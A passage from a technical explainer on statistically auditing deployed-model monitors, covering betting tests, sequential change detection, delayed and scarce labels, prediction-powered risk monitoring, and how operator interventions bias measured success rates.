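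Betting in the opposite direction, with the factor 1 + λ(u − F), tests whether the failure rate is below u. With λ = 0.5 and u = 1%, the wealth reaches 20 after 601 harmless changes, and each harmful change adds about 137 to the number of harmless ones needed. Engineers can therefore keep adding cases until the evidence is strong enough, which the Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't allow. But Timans and colleagues note that the result holds only while conditions stay the same.

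### Tracking calibration and risk

A forecaster who predicts too high in the first half of the year and too low in the second can look calibrated over the whole year. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, designed betting tests to detect this in weather forecasts. The tests use the position of each outcome within its forecast distribution. These positions are spread evenly if the forecasts are calibrated, so the test bets that any unevenness seen so far will continue. A one-sided version bets in only one direction, either that outcomes are too low relative to the forecasts or that they are too high.

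Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average loss since deployment. They compute an upper bound on the loss from calibration data and a lower bound on the loss in use that holds at all times simultaneously. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. Their method allows the true loss to drift in any way but, unlike the betting test, requires independent cases.

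The method ignores harmless shifts because it reacts only to a higher loss. In a test with distorted images of handwritten digits, moving the digits was the only distortion that consistently harmed the classifier, although it looks the least serious to people. In a test with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently triggered the alarm.

An average over all cases since deployment reacts slowly to a late change. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention a standard remedy: start a new test at every case and sound the alarm when any test rejects. A false alarm is then certain eventually, and the guarantee is only that the average time until one is at least 1/α cases. At α = 0.05 that could be as few as 20 cases, so the company needs a much smaller α. With α = 0.0001 the average is at least 10,000 cases, but detecting a rise from 1% to 5% takes about three times as long as before.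 A similar scheme from *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) detects larger rises in the loss rate sooner.

### Late and scarce outcomes

The harm from a code change may take 30 days to appear. If failures can be found within a day but a change counts as harmless only after 30, the first outcomes to arrive are all failures, and even a good monitor will seem to fail. The auditor should take changes in the order the monitor judged them and wait the full 30 days for each.

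Waiting creates another problem when outcomes are related. With one change a day, 30 bets are open at once, and a single outage could decide several of them. Arnold and colleagues divide the cases among 30 separate bettors. Each takes every 30th case, so it settles one bet before placing the next. They then average each bettor's highest wealth so far. For a delay of h steps, they reject when this average reaches e × ln(h)/α, which is 185 instead of 20 for h = 30 and α = 0.05. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) also raises the threshold by the factor e × ln(h).

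Another approach counts every open bet as if it will have the worst possible outcome. According to *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026), a correction that keeps the process valid at all times can severely weaken the test. Bets on a whole forecast distribution can lose nearly everything on one outcome, but with λ = 4 and u = 1%, the simple bet on failures can lose at most 4%. Raising the threshold for the bettors' average current wealth from 20 to 20.8 is therefore enough. The larger drawback is that each bettor bets on only one change in 30. The company can avoid this by using a single bettor if it is willing to assume that the changes are independent.

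Labels may also be scarce. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to label many cases and people to label a few. Their estimate of the loss is

(average loss by model labels, on the many) + (average of true loss − loss by model labels, on the few).

The second term removes the model's bias on average, so the false-alarm guarantee holds no matter how poor the model is. A better model makes the estimate less noisy and the alarm faster.

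With one true label and 15 model labels per step, the results were:

| Task | Risk passes the limit | Alarm, true labels only | Alarm, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with growing noise | step 600 | about 800 | about 760 |
| Language model given harder questions | step 280 | about 530 | about 500 |

The delay fell by 20% and 12%. For the language model, using GPT-4.1, the strongest labelling model, brought the alarm forward to step 450, while the weakest gave almost no benefit until the method learned to rely on it less. In the image test, a monitor without any true labels never raised the alarm. Such monitors need assumptions about the deployed model's calibration, which an audit is meant to check. The overall false-alarm limit in these experiments was 25%, and a stricter limit would lengthen all the delays.

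### Outcomes that an intervention hides

When an operator stops a run because it looks dangerous, nobody learns how it would have ended. Suppose the monitor reports a 0.99 probability of success for each of 1,000 runs, 30 of which would fail if left alone. The operator stops 40 runs, including 25 of those 30. The remaining 960 runs have five failures, a success rate of 99.5%, so the monitor appears conservative. Without the operator, the success rate would have been 97%, two points below the monitor's report.

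The cautious remedy is to count every stopped run as a failure. This gives 95.5%, which is below the true 97%, and a Clopper–Pearson bound computed from these counts is valid however the operator chose which runs to stop. The bound becomes more conservative as the number of interventions grows. If a monitor's alarms stop half of all runs, the measured success rate cannot exceed 50%.

A more informative method is to find out what would have happened in a random sample of the stopped cases. Engineers can continue a tenth of the stopped runs in a simulator, and reviewers can try a tenth of the blocked code changes on a copy of the system. Each failure they find counts as ten. The betting test remains valid because the expected weighted number of failures is the same as if every case had been followed to the end. But the simulator or copy must be realistic enough to reproduce the failures.

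Recording stopped runs as safe is the most dangerous choice. A car that brakes whenever its monitor reports a 0.60 probability of safety will seldom crash in those cases, so 0.60 will look far too low. Recalibrating on these data raises the score until the car no longer brakes. The engineers therefore have to decide whether the reported probability is the chance of staying safe with the brake or without it, and record the outcomes to match.
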